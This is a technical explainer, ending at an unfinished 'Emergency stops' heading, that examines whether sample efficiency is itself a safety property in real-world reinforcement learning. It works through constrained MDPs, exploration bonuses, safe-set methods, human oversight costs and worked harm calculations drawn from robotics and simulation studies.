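# Is sample efficiency itself a safety property in real-world reinforcement learning?

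## What do sample efficiency and safety mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns a task by trying actions and observing how well they turn out. Much of its success has come in games and simulators, where a bad move does no real harm and the agent can play as many rounds as it needs. In the real world, a bad move can break a machine or hurt a person. An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer real trials to reach a given level of performance. Since something can go wrong in every trial, a more sample-efficient agent seems safer, and one could go further and call sample efficiency a safety property in its own right. Whether that is correct depends partly on which definitions of "sample efficiency" and "safety" are used.

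### A robot arm learns to insert a plug

In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push a plug into a socket. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state. In this task, the state consists of images from two wrist cameras, the gripper's position and velocity, and the forces acting on it. The agent then chooses an action, which is a small change in the gripper's position and orientation. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and here it depends only on whether a person marks the plug as inserted. An episode ends with success or after 300 steps. These details vary between laboratories. In *Event2Reward* (2026), the arm starts with the plug already in its gripper, has at most 190 steps, and succeeds only if the plug is fully seated.

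An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so a plug inserted sooner counts for more. An interaction, or sample, is one step in which the agent acts on the real system and observes the result, though many authors count whole episodes instead.

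Random motions almost never put a plug in a socket, so the agent has to explore, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain to learn about them. Exploration is the worrying part of training on hardware. Liu and colleagues looked at when a human supervisor has to step in during such training. The arm may hover around one spot, keep moving away from the socket because the agent has overestimated the value of doing so, hit an obstacle, or jam close to the target.

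Their own system replaced the supervisor with automatic rules built from a single human demonstration. One rule steers the arm back when it strays more than about two centimetres from the demonstrated path. After eight minutes of training, with the same scene in every episode, the policy inserted the plug in 50 of 50 test episodes without any steering. SERL, the earlier system they built on, inserted the plug in 0 of 50 after the same training time with 20 demonstrations.

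### Measuring sample efficiency

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the simplest measure, which is the smallest amount of data an algorithm needs to produce a policy above a fixed level of performance. For the plug, this could be the number of steps until the policy succeeds 95 times in 100. The result depends on the level chosen, because an algorithm can reach 80% quickly but take very long to reach 99%.

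Theorists usually set the target performance level relative to the best possible policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) calls an algorithm (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, after a stated number of episodes, it outputs a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. For problems small enough to list every state, the worst-case number of episodes is known to grow as S·A·H³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of episodes. A robot with cameras has far too many possible states for this formula to be directly useful, so the theory has to assume further structure in the problem.

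Regret measures the total reward lost during learning. Let Δₖ be the gap between the expected return of the best policy and that of the policy used in episode k. The regret after T episodes is the sum Δ₁ + … + Δ_T. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, compare regret with the PAC measure N_ε, the number of episodes whose gap exceeds ε, and point out that a few severe mistakes can produce the same regret as many small ones. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1. One learner has a gap of 1 in its first episode and none afterwards, while another has a gap of 0.01 in each of its first hundred episodes and none afterwards. Both have a regret of 1. At ε = 0.5, N_ε is 1 for the first learner and 0 for the second, whereas at ε = 0.005 the counts are 1 and 100. In medicine, the two learners would correspond to a rare severe complication and a frequent mild side effect. N_ε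 excludes gaps of ε or less, so an algorithm can satisfy a PAC guarantee even if it stays ε/2 below the best policy forever.

Each of these gaps is a difference in reward, so regret reflects harm only if someone has written that harm into the reward. In the plug task, an episode earns zero whether the arm misses the socket or cracks it.

Experimenters often prefer the area under the learning curve. In *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe learning methods, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plot return against the number of steps taken, then divide the area under the curve by the length of training and by the best final return among the methods compared. A method that reaches a high return early scores close to 1, while one that catches up only at the end scores lower. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine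 and colleagues (2020) use a similar measure, regret before convergence, along with the share of later episodes that fall back below the converged level. The second measure is useful because a learner can reach that level quickly but fail to stay there.

None of these measures includes computation. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) uses a benchmark that allows an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games, about two hours of human play per game. Training five networks together, instead of the one used by an earlier agent, raised the typical score from 0.84 to 0.96, where 1 is average human performance. The number of interactions stayed the same, but the amount of computation rose about eightfold. Training time can also differ when the number of samples is the same. Tomilin and colleagues ran two standard algorithms for 500 million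 simulated steps each, and one took 41 minutes while the other took 13. A training time, such as the eight minutes for the plug, is therefore only a rough indication of how many samples were used.

### Where the savings come from

An agent that needs less fresh experience must get its information from other sources. There are four main ones, and most practical systems combine several.

First, an agent can reuse old experience by storing its past steps in a replay buffer and sampling them repeatedly. *Learning From Failures* (2026) traces this technique to the early Atari-playing agents and describes it as a core component of modern methods. The number of learning updates per real step is called the replay ratio. DQN, the best known of those early agents, made one update for every four steps, while BBF, the agent that Feigenbaum and colleagues extended, does best with eight updates for every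 step. Reuse relies on the old records still being a fair guide to the situations the agent meets under its current policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent relies entirely on old records, because it learns from a fixed log, such as hospital records, with no new interaction.

An agent can also practise in a world model, a learned predictor of what happens next. It trains the model on its real experience, then plans or rehearses inside it. *WorldSample* (2026) applies this idea to real robot arms, on tasks that include fitting a shaped block into a hole. The agent relies on the model's predictions being right where it practises. This typically fails through model exploitation, in which a policy looks good only because the model predicts its results wrongly.

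Demonstrations and pretraining give an agent experience it did not have to gather. Liu and colleagues used one demonstration, and *WorldSample* starts each task with 20. Engineers can also build human knowledge into the design of the task. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), where a robot learns to insert industrial connectors, the engineers let the agent control only the final insertion, along three axes, so it has much less to learn. In all these cases, the agent relies on someone else's experience applying to its own task.

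Finally, an agent can choose its experiments better. Dann and colleagues propose an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, so the agent spends its trials on the actions it knows least about. Other methods train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Both approaches rely on the agent's own estimate of what it does not yet know. Of these sources of sample efficiency, only this one works by directing the agent towards uncertain actions, which may not be desirable near a fragile socket.

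### Safety as a constraint

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2019) listed nine challenges that keep reinforcement learning out of real systems. Learning from limited samples is the second, and safety constraints are the fourth. They measure sample efficiency by the amount of data needed, and safety by the number of violations of each constraint. The two challenges overlap somewhat, because the one on limited samples also includes acting safely throughout learning and learning from a mistake without having to repeat it several times. The 2020 follow-up reorders the list but still keeps the two separate. Shithil and Liu (2026) seem to make the same distinction in *SEVI*. They write that as real-world learning becomes more sample-efficient, a central remaining challenge is to reduce unsafe interactions during training, which suggests they don't think sample efficiency alone solves that problem.

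The standard way to state a safety requirement is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c and a limit d to an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below d. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. For a robot that inserts a USB plug, Shithil and Liu set the cost to 1 at any step with a safety violation and to 0 otherwise. On real hardware, the cost signal comes from force thresholds, from regions the arm must keep out of, or from a person who labels failures.

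This definition limits the average number of violations, so if d is 0.01 violations per episode, a policy that jams the plug hard once in a hundred episodes complies. With a cost of 0 or 1, a scratched socket also counts the same as a ruined wrist joint. Designers can grade the cost by severity, as in some of the CRAX tasks, but they have to know in advance which outcomes to grade. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators of real systems often take their safety constraints for granted and never write them down.

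The definition also doesn't specify when the limit has to hold. Some methods aim for safety during learning, for example with a safety filter that checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Others violate the constraints during training but produce a final policy that satisfies them. The common Lagrangian methods put an adjustable penalty on cost and increase the penalty while the agent is over the limit. According to *ProSh* (2025), these methods move towards a safe policy but don't formally guarantee safety, either during training or in the final policy.

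Safety during training and safety of the finished policy can differ widely. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four methods exceeded the cost limit over the whole of training. On a task in which a simulated humanoid must walk without exceeding a speed limit, all four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training, which a table of final results would not show. Sample efficiency directly affects the learning phase by shortening it. It affects the residual failure rate, meaning how often the finished policy still fails in use, only through the level of performance at which one decides to stop training.

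### Three senses of "safety property"

"Safety" has an exact meaning in software verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that "something will not happen", from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a more precise definition. A property is a safety property if every infinite run of a program that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterward can repair the violation.

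"The contact force never exceeds the set limit" is a safety property of the plug robot in this sense, because one force reading above the limit violates it permanently. "The plug eventually goes in" is a liveness property, because the next attempt might succeed after any number of failures. A safety property can be easy to satisfy. Lamport notes in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of a later tutorial, that a rule against two processes being in a critical section of code at once holds trivially if no process ever enters it. Similarly, an arm that never moves never presses too hard. A limit on expected cost in a constrained Markov decision process is not a safety property in this strict sense, because no single run can refute an average.

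In a weaker sense, a feature is a safety property if it cannot raise harm when all else stays fixed. A lighter robot arm qualifies because it strikes with less energy than a heavy one at the same speed and along the same path. But the owner of a lighter arm may well decide to run it faster, and then all else is not fixed. The simple argument for sample efficiency has the same form. If the average harm per interaction does not change, fewer interactions add up to less harm.

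In the weakest sense, a safety property is a feature that usually reduces harm in practice, after everything else has adjusted. Starting from a demonstration is a plausible example. Liu and colleagues recorded theirs at a safe distance from the obstacles around the robot, so steering the arm towards the recorded path also keeps it away from them. If someone later moves a clamp onto that path, the same steering drives the arm into the clamp. No proof or thought experiment can show how often that happens. Calling sample efficiency a safety property in this sense would require knowing how much harm fast and slow learners have done in real use, and under what conditions.

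## Why would fewer interactions mean less harm?

The usual argument is that every interaction is a chance for something to go wrong, so fewer interactions mean fewer failures. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a method for exploring safely with few samples, assumes that any interaction may end in catastrophic failure because the agent is never certain what an action will do. Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, argue that agents that practise in a learned model need fewer real samples "and therefore, failures". Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, consider it even more important to reduce real interactions when each one might violate a safety constraint.

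The "therefore" depends on some premises that are easy to miss, and it helps to write them down.

### Counting the harm

Let N be the number of training interactions and h the average harm per interaction. Let M be the number of times people use the finished policy, and q the average harm per use. Then

expected total harm = N·h + M·q.

The argument from exposure only looks at N. It works if h and q don't rise when N falls, and if M stays the same. (M may well change, since a firm that can train a robot in an afternoon will probably put more robots to work.)

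Suppose a slow learner needs 100,000 interactions and does harm once in every 1,000. Its training causes 100 harms. A faster learner that needs 10,000 interactions causes 10 harms at the same rate. But if the faster learner explores more boldly and does harm once in every 50 interactions, it causes 200, twice as many as the slow one. The two break even if the faster learner does harm once in every 100 interactions, because a tenfold rise in the harm rate offsets a tenfold cut in interactions. Rises in the harm rate do occur. In the CRAX tasks, the method that Tomilin and colleagues found quickest to gain reward on average also generally overshot the cost limit most during training.

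Suppose h stays at 1 in 1,000, so the faster learner avoids 90 harms in training, and people then use the policy a million times. If q is 1 in 10,000, deployment causes 100 harms. If the faster learner's policy is a little worse and q is 3 in 10,000, deployment causes 300, and the extra 200 outweigh the 90 avoided in training. Even a rise to 1.9 in 10,000 would cancel the benefit. With ten million uses, a rise to 1.09 in 10,000 would cancel it, and detecting a difference that small would take millions of test runs. The exposure argument is therefore strongest where training makes up much of a system's operation, as in a robotics laboratory, and weakest for a policy deployed in millions of products.

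### Samples and violations falling together

*SAMBA* (Cowen-Rivers, Palenicek and colleagues, 2022) provides figures for most of the terms in this formula, although only for simulated tasks. Its agent learns a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, and improves its policy inside that model. A constraint limits the conditional value-at-risk, the average safety cost over the worst 1 − α share of runs, so the agent can't offset a few terrible runs with many harmless ones.

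SAMBA's agent also explores outward from the data it already has. It scores a state and action by how much the model's prediction would change if one data point were missing, and this score is high only near existing data. The common practice of exploring wherever the model is most uncertain would lead a careful learner into dangerous regions, because it has little data from them.

One task is to control a pendulum that incurs a safety cost whenever it enters a hazard region. The table shows the results for five of the methods compared. The cost per training sample is the ratio of the two columns before it.

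| Method | Training samples | Total cost in training | Cost per training sample | Cost over 10,000 test steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (no model, no safety constraint) | 1,000,000 | 109,000 | 0.11 | 4,900 |
| STRPO (TRPO with a safety constraint) | 1,000,000 | 33,000 | 0.03 | 2,100 |
| MBPO (neural-network model, no constraint) | 90,000 | 50,000 | 0.56 | 5,600 |
| PPILCO (Gaussian process, no constraint) | 2,000 | 40 | 0.02 | 4,500 |
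| SAMBA (Gaussian process, constraint, cautious exploration) | 1,600 | 10 | 0.006 | 2,000 |

MBPO used about a tenth of TRPO's samples but incurred about five times the cost per sample, so its total cost was about half of TRPO's. The premise about h is false here, but the conclusion still holds. In the other two tasks in the comparison, MBPO's total was again far below TRPO's, with a higher cost per sample in one and a lower cost in the other. SAMBA reduced both the number of samples and the cost per sample, and its total was roughly a ten-thousandth of TRPO's.

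Most of that reduction seems to come from the Gaussian process, since PPILCO has no safety constraint and its training cost was already down to 40. But PPILCO's finished policy incurred about twice as much cost per step of use as STRPO's. By the formula, PPILCO incurs about 33,000 less cost than STRPO in training but 0.24 more per step of use, so after about 137,000 steps of use it has done more total harm than STRPO, which needed 500 times as many samples. Even SAMBA's policy incurred as much cost in about 50 steps of use as in all of training.

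Cowen-Rivers and colleagues expect the cautious exploration to hold an agent back in harder settings, such as a humanoid robot learning to stand and then run, where the agent has to try things unlike anything in its data.

### Early mistakes and the people who catch them

So far h has been a single average, but harm is rarely spread evenly over training. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that early exploration sometimes drives a real arm into unsafe parts of its workspace. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), an operator took control whenever failure was imminent but still recoverable, controlling roughly 15–20% of the steps early in training and 0–3% near the end.

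The safety benefit of faster learning therefore depends on which interactions it saves. Suppose a run has 2,000 early steps with a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 8,000 later steps with a rate of 1 in 1,000, which makes 28 harms. Halving the early phase removes 1,000 steps and 10 harms, while halving the later phase removes 4,000 steps but only 4 harms. An agent that gets past its bad early policies sooner is safer than we would expect from its sample count alone. One that only skips the final refinement of its policy avoids few harms and may end up with a higher q.

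A person can also watch all of a short run. Someone can sit beside a robot with a hand on the stop button for two hours, but not for two months. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) examined how much human time such oversight takes in *Trial without Error*. They slowed down Atari games so that a person could check each action and replace any that would lead to a "catastrophe", which in Pong meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over. In Pong and Space Invaders no catastrophes occurred, compared with more than ten thousand in each game without oversight. In Road Runner, where the ways of dying were more varied, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

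The human time needed is

C = t × ρ × N_cat,

where t is the time a person takes per observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic actions the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year of watching.

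A more sample-efficient agent would reach those rooms sooner and shorten the wait. But it can also increase the human time needed. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting 120 examples from such an agent would have taken 110 days. This increase only matters if the aim is to train an automatic overseer. If a person watches until training ends, a shorter run always takes less human time.

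In current robotics, human supervision is often looser than watching every step. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), one operator supervised four robots at once, in sessions of six to eight and a half hours depending on the method. Two operators had already spent 64 person-hours recording demonstrations, so much of the human effort came before the first supervised step. In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) had an operator place the objects for each episode and step in when the policy failed. Together, the operator and the robot completed 98% of the episodes. They observe that the operator becomes increasingly passive as the policy improves, if the starting positions are spread evenly. A passive operator may well be slower to catch the next failure, and Liu and colleagues list fatigue and delay among the reasons why human supervision limits how long training can run.

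It is also unclear how well people spot danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who were familiar with remotely operating robots supervised a simulated arm during training. They tended to step in when the arm had stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. Lack of progress is a poor sign of danger, because a stalled arm is often harmless and an arm that is making progress may be about to hit a glass.

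The same problem affects attempts to ration human attention. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) gave a simulated arm a fixed number of requests for help, which it could use only when its learning stalled or got worse. It learned to pick up a cube every time with about half the requests of an arm that could ask at every step. Asking at random moments worked equally well on this easy task, and neither rule uses danger to decide when to ask. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) considers leaving the decision to an operator's judgement or a learned predictor of risk, but cautions that nobody has shown that either detects every unsafe state.

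Training runs may also be short because their tasks are narrow. Ankile and colleagues tested RLPD, the learning algorithm behind several fast robot-training systems, on a simulated assembly task. It reached 84% success when the starting positions varied little and 0% when they varied widely. With human interventions, the figures were 94% and 2%. If the people who use a robot put objects down anywhere on the table, then after a two-hour run on a narrow range of positions, the robot will either need more training or have a higher q.

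### Learning a limit, and learning again after a change

An agent with no prior knowledge and no model can't know that an action is catastrophic until it has tried that action or something similar. A car that learns this way has to hit a post to learn to avoid posts. A learner that needs three collisions does less harm than one that needs three hundred. In this case, sample efficiency directly reduces harm because needing fewer samples means having fewer accidents.

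The agent also has to remember what it learned. Saunders and colleagues trained a Pong agent with nobody blocking its actions, and penalized each catastrophe by more than the agent could earn in a game. Its catastrophe rate fell but never reached zero. To find out why, they studied an agent whose forbidden moves a classifier blocked, and found that it still attempted them in about 1 in 100 episodes after mastering the game. The attempts stopped when they switched off learning and made the policy always take its top-rated action, but not when they made only the second change. They concluded that the agent forgot the danger while avoiding it and had to rediscover it from time to time. Such an agent could learn a limit from very few accidents and still have more of them for as long as it keeps learning.

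Conditions also change after training, for example when a floor becomes slippery or a joint wears. Each time, the agent has to learn again, which adds another N·h to the total. An agent that adapts slowly also spends longer using a policy that no longer fits, which raises q until it adapts.

Ni and Kamgarpour address this with a form of meta reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. The agent first trains in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. This training produces near-optimal policies for different versions of the task, plus one cautious policy that meets the safety constraint in all of them. In the real task, the agent starts from the cautious policy and gradually mixes in better ones. With high probability, every policy it tries satisfies the constraint on expected cost.

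Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of real samples an agent needs after earlier training to get within ε of the best policy grows as C(D)/ε², where C(D) measures how varied the tasks are. Without that training, even an agent with no safety constraint needs at least on the order of S·A/ε² samples, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. C(D) can be much smaller than S·A when the tasks are similar. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound for the C(D)/ε² rate, so no algorithm can do substantially better in the hardest cases.

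For this method, a theorem replaces the assumption that h stays under control while N falls. The theorem requires that a single policy exist that is safe, with some margin, in every version of the task that could arise. This is a demanding condition. For a self-driving car, it would mean one way of driving that avoids collisions on every road and in all weather. The experiments use a gridworld, a simple simulated board on which the agent moves from square to square.

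### Training with no unsafe steps

If real interactions are dangerous and expensive to watch, one could try to remove them from training altogether. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) makes the general case for letting agents explore in learned simulators, where a catastrophe has no real consequences. The benefit depends on the simulator being accurate enough.

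*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) directly compares training in an environment with training in a learned simulator of it. The study used the video game Car Racing as a stand-in for the real world and counted driving on the grass as unsafe. An agent that trained in the game with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm spent about 50,000 steps on the grass before reaching its best performance. The agents that trained in the learned simulator had no unsafe training steps.

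Their method begins with a world model built from recorded driving. A person drives inside that model for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and then compares 500 pairs of short clips, which takes about an hour. For each pair, the person first marks whether each clip is safe, and chooses the better one only if both are. From these answers the system learns a reward function that puts safety first. The finished agent drives in the real game by simulating 15 possible action sequences, executing the first four steps of the best one, and planning again.

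The zero is correct, but it only counts steps taken by the agent. The researchers built the simulator from 600 episodes of 1,000 steps each, which they drove themselves in the real game. They drove safely most of the time but sometimes drove unsafely on purpose so that the model would include failures. A car driven onto the grass does the same damage whether a person or the agent is driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues assume that such recordings already exist, in which case using them adds no new harm. Where they don't exist, someone has to produce them, and the researchers suggest using gentle failures, such as a vehicle rolling into foam barriers or a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. This makes each accident less severe, which lowers h, but it doesn't reduce the number of accidents.

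Safe training also didn't guarantee safe driving afterwards. A second group of agents learned in the same simulator from answers about which clip the person preferred, with no questions about safety. These agents also had no unsafe training steps, but in use they drove on the grass significantly more often than the agents trained with safety judgements. Since N·h was zero for both groups, the difference in q came from what people had told the agents about safety. The safer agents scored lower because they slowed down for bends.

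The researchers separately tested how much real driving the simulator needed by rebuilding it from fewer recordings. With 25 episodes instead of 600, the simulator could barely reproduce a bend, yet the agent trained with safety judgements drove only slightly worse and still mostly kept off the grass. With 10 episodes, the car could hardly drive. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, they used 800 episodes and found that the simulator generally needed more recordings to support good driving.

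## Do faster learners take fewer risks per interaction?

The average harm per interaction, h, will probably sometimes rise when an agent learns from fewer trials. An agent learns little from actions whose results it can already predict, so it learns faster by trying uncertain ones, and some actions are uncertain because the agent has been avoiding them. But an agent can also need fewer samples because it stays within a small part of its environment, which may well lower h.

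### How an exploration bonus works

Many sample-efficient algorithms are optimistic, which means they treat an uncertain action as leading to a good result until the data rule that out. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) analyses an optimistic algorithm for tasks with a safety constraint. Like the algorithm of Dann and colleagues, it gives each action a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. The main part of the bonus is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in a given state.

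Suppose the bonus is exactly 1/√N, and a robot arm can push a plug gently or hard. It has pushed gently 100 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and hard 4 times, with an average of 0.3. Gentle pushing scores 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and hard pushing scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the arm pushes hard. If the average for hard pushes stays at 0.3, their score falls to 0.75, then 0.71, then 0.68, and the arm goes back to pushing gently after three more hard pushes. Those three pushes were statistically worthwhile, because four attempts were too few to show that pushing hard is worse, but each one also risked cracking the socket.

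The algorithm treats safety costs in the same optimistic way. It subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of each action and replaces any negative result with zero. If the four hard pushes had an average cost of 0.4, the algorithm would compute 0.4 − 0.5, replace the result with zero, and treat hard pushing as harmless. The less data the agent has on a dangerous action, the safer the action appears. The algorithm subtracts the bonus because an overestimated cost could make it rule out the best permitted policy before it has enough data to judge that policy.

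Liu, Li and Yang note that this underestimates the total cost. When the finished policy must not exceed the limit at all, they compensate by having the algorithm aim for a slightly lower limit. The reduction is constant throughout training, but the bonuses are largest at the start, so early policies can still exceed the true limit.

### Learning inside a growing safe set

An agent can also explore using only policies that its data show to be safe, and enlarge this set as it learns, as in *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024). The agent starts with at least one safe policy, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations. It fits a model of the system that includes the uncertainty of each prediction. For each policy in the set, it calculates the worst-case cost, which is the expected cost under the worst model that still fits the data. A new policy can join if it is similar enough to one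 already in the set that the existing policy's worst-case cost, plus a bound on how much the two policies' costs can differ, does not exceed the limit d. The agent then runs the policy in the set whose trajectory it can predict least well, updates the model, and repeats.

Suppose the limit is 10 and a policy in the set has a worst-case cost of 9. A similar policy whose cost could be up to 3 higher cannot be added, because 9 + 3 is more than 10. After a few more episodes the model is more precise, and the first policy's worst-case cost falls to 6. The second policy can now be added, because 6 + 3 is less than 10, even though its true cost has not changed.

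The trials that enlarge the safe set are often near its edge. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), which applies the same idea to tuning a system's settings, gives an example with a single setting. The best safe value lies beyond the right edge of the region already known to be safe. A standard optimiser concentrates on the left edge, because the best value within the current region is probably there, so it never learns that the region could extend further to the right. The paper proposes choosing safe trials that reveal as much as possible about whether untested values are safe.

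As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays at or below d in every episode. This caps h but doesn't minimise it. The agent can pick any policy in the set, so it may begin with one whose expected cost is almost zero and later run policies whose expected cost is close to d. Learning can also be slow under the proof, because the number of episodes it requires rises with the number of times the set has to expand, and roughly with the sixth power of the episode length.

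Taking more risks doesn't necessarily make an agent learn faster, either. In one simulated task, an agent has to swing up a pole attached to a cart and receives a reward only when it is close to succeeding. An agent that explored at random, without considering safety or targeting what it didn't know, failed to learn a useful model, while ActSafe succeeded.

### Speed and violations in the CRAX tasks

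The CRAX tasks allow a comparison of learning speed and harm during training. Tomilin and colleagues trained four safe-learning methods on the easiest version of eight simulated tasks. Each run lasted 500 million steps, and they averaged over ten runs that differed only in their random seed. Their measure of speed, reward efficiency, is the scaled area under the learning curve described earlier. Their measure of harm is the cumulative violation,

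(1/(d·T)) ∫₀ᵀ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt,

where C(t) is the cost per episode of the policy after t steps, d is the cost limit of 25, and T is the length of training. A value of 0.5 means that the excess over the limit, averaged over training, was half the limit. Since T was the same for every method, a higher value means more harm per interaction.

A method called P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, at 0.59. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, in which a simple robot must circle a point without leaving a permitted area. On the humanoid walking task with a speed limit, P3O exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average.

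This fits the idea that fast learners take more risks, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. No method ever exceeded the limit on two of the eight tasks, so P3O was the worst on five of the six tasks where any method did. Four methods are also too few to separate the effect of speed from the other differences between them. PPOLag and PPOPID had similar mean efficiencies of 0.51 and 0.48, but PPOPID violated the limit less on every task where either of them did. Both are Lagrangian methods, and PPOPID's version is designed to stop the safety penalty from lagging behind and then overshooting, so its lower harm seems to come from better control of the penalty. FOCOPS, the fourth method, never exceeded the limit on the humanoid task, but it also barely learned the task.

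Since every method trained for the same number of steps, the comparison doesn't show which would do the least total harm. An engineer who used P3O could stop training once the policy was good enough, but the comparison doesn't account for the harm this would avoid. None of the four methods is sample-efficient by the standards of real robotics. The simulated humanoid chooses an action every 0.015 seconds, so 500 million steps would take about 87 days of continuous walking. Tomilin and colleagues didn't test any methods that learn a model, which generally need far fewer samples.

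Some results point the other way. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a new way to impose known constraints on a robot's movements. The method generally led to faster learning with fewer or about as many violations, except in the first rounds of training. In an air hockey task, faster movements sometimes caused small violations, which the paper attributes to inaccuracies in the robot model, which leaves out the motors' torque and the low-level controller.

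### How many episodes does zero violation take?

Experiments like these compare particular algorithms, whereas theory can show how much harder safety makes learning for any algorithm. Liu, Li and Yang consider tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, in which each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. The algorithm must end with a policy whose expected reward per episode is within ε of the best achievable with an expected cost of at most d. The Slater constant, ζ, is how far the lowest achievable expected cost falls below d.

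If the finished policy may exceed the cost limit by up to ε, the algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same rate given earlier for learning with no constraint. If the finished policy must not exceed the limit, the algorithm needs about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

The ratio between the two formulas is H²/ζ², which is 100/0.25 = 400 when H = 10 and ζ = 0.5. For a small task with 20 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, they give 80,000 and 32 million episodes. If the safest policy leaves a larger margin, so that ζ = 5, the ratio falls to 4.

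The extra factor comes from the lowered limit. While the agent is still learning how the system behaves, its policies exceed the limit, by a total of at most about √(SAH³K) over K episodes. If the algorithm aims for d − Δ instead of d, it builds up a reserve of KΔ, which covers the excess once K is greater than SAH³/Δ². A larger Δ would require fewer episodes, but it also rules out some good policies, which can reduce reward by up to ΔH/ζ per episode. To keep that loss below ε/2, Liu, Li and Yang set Δ = ζε/(2H). Substituting this into SAH³/Δ² gives 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which is the strict rate with its constant of 4. In the example, the reserve takes so long to build up because Δ is only 0.025.

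A better algorithm couldn't remove this need for more samples. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies an easier problem, in which the learner has a simulator and can sample the result of any action in any state. It proves that even then, some tasks require the larger number of samples if the finished policy must not violate the constraint. Liu, Li and Yang observe that the same lower bound applies to an agent that learns by interaction, since one could always run such an agent inside the simulator.

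In the worst case, therefore, an engineer who insists on no violations in the finished policy has to train for much longer than one who accepts small violations, and the additional training carries its own risks.

### Violations along the way

The "zero violation" in the strict result refers only to the policy the algorithm returns at the end. Liu, Li and Yang also bound violations during learning, but they add up the differences between cost and limit over all episodes, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. If the limit is 1 and two episodes have expected costs of 0.5 and 1.5, the total violation is zero. They mention a stricter measure from earlier work, which counts only the episodes above the limit and would give 0.5 here.

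Even the returned policy can be unsafe. It is a mixture of all the policies used in training, which in effect means picking one of them at random for each episode. Its average cost is within the limit, but any episode can still run one of the bad early policies, so few people would want it controlling a robot near them.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the learning phase. Its algorithm can commit violations during an initial phase, while it estimates how the system behaves, but with high probability every policy it runs afterwards is safe. The total violation is therefore at most the number of episodes in the initial phase times the largest possible violation per episode, however long the agent goes on learning. Sample efficiency would directly help here, because an agent that needed half as many episodes for its estimates would have half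 as many in which it could do harm.

### Emergency stops

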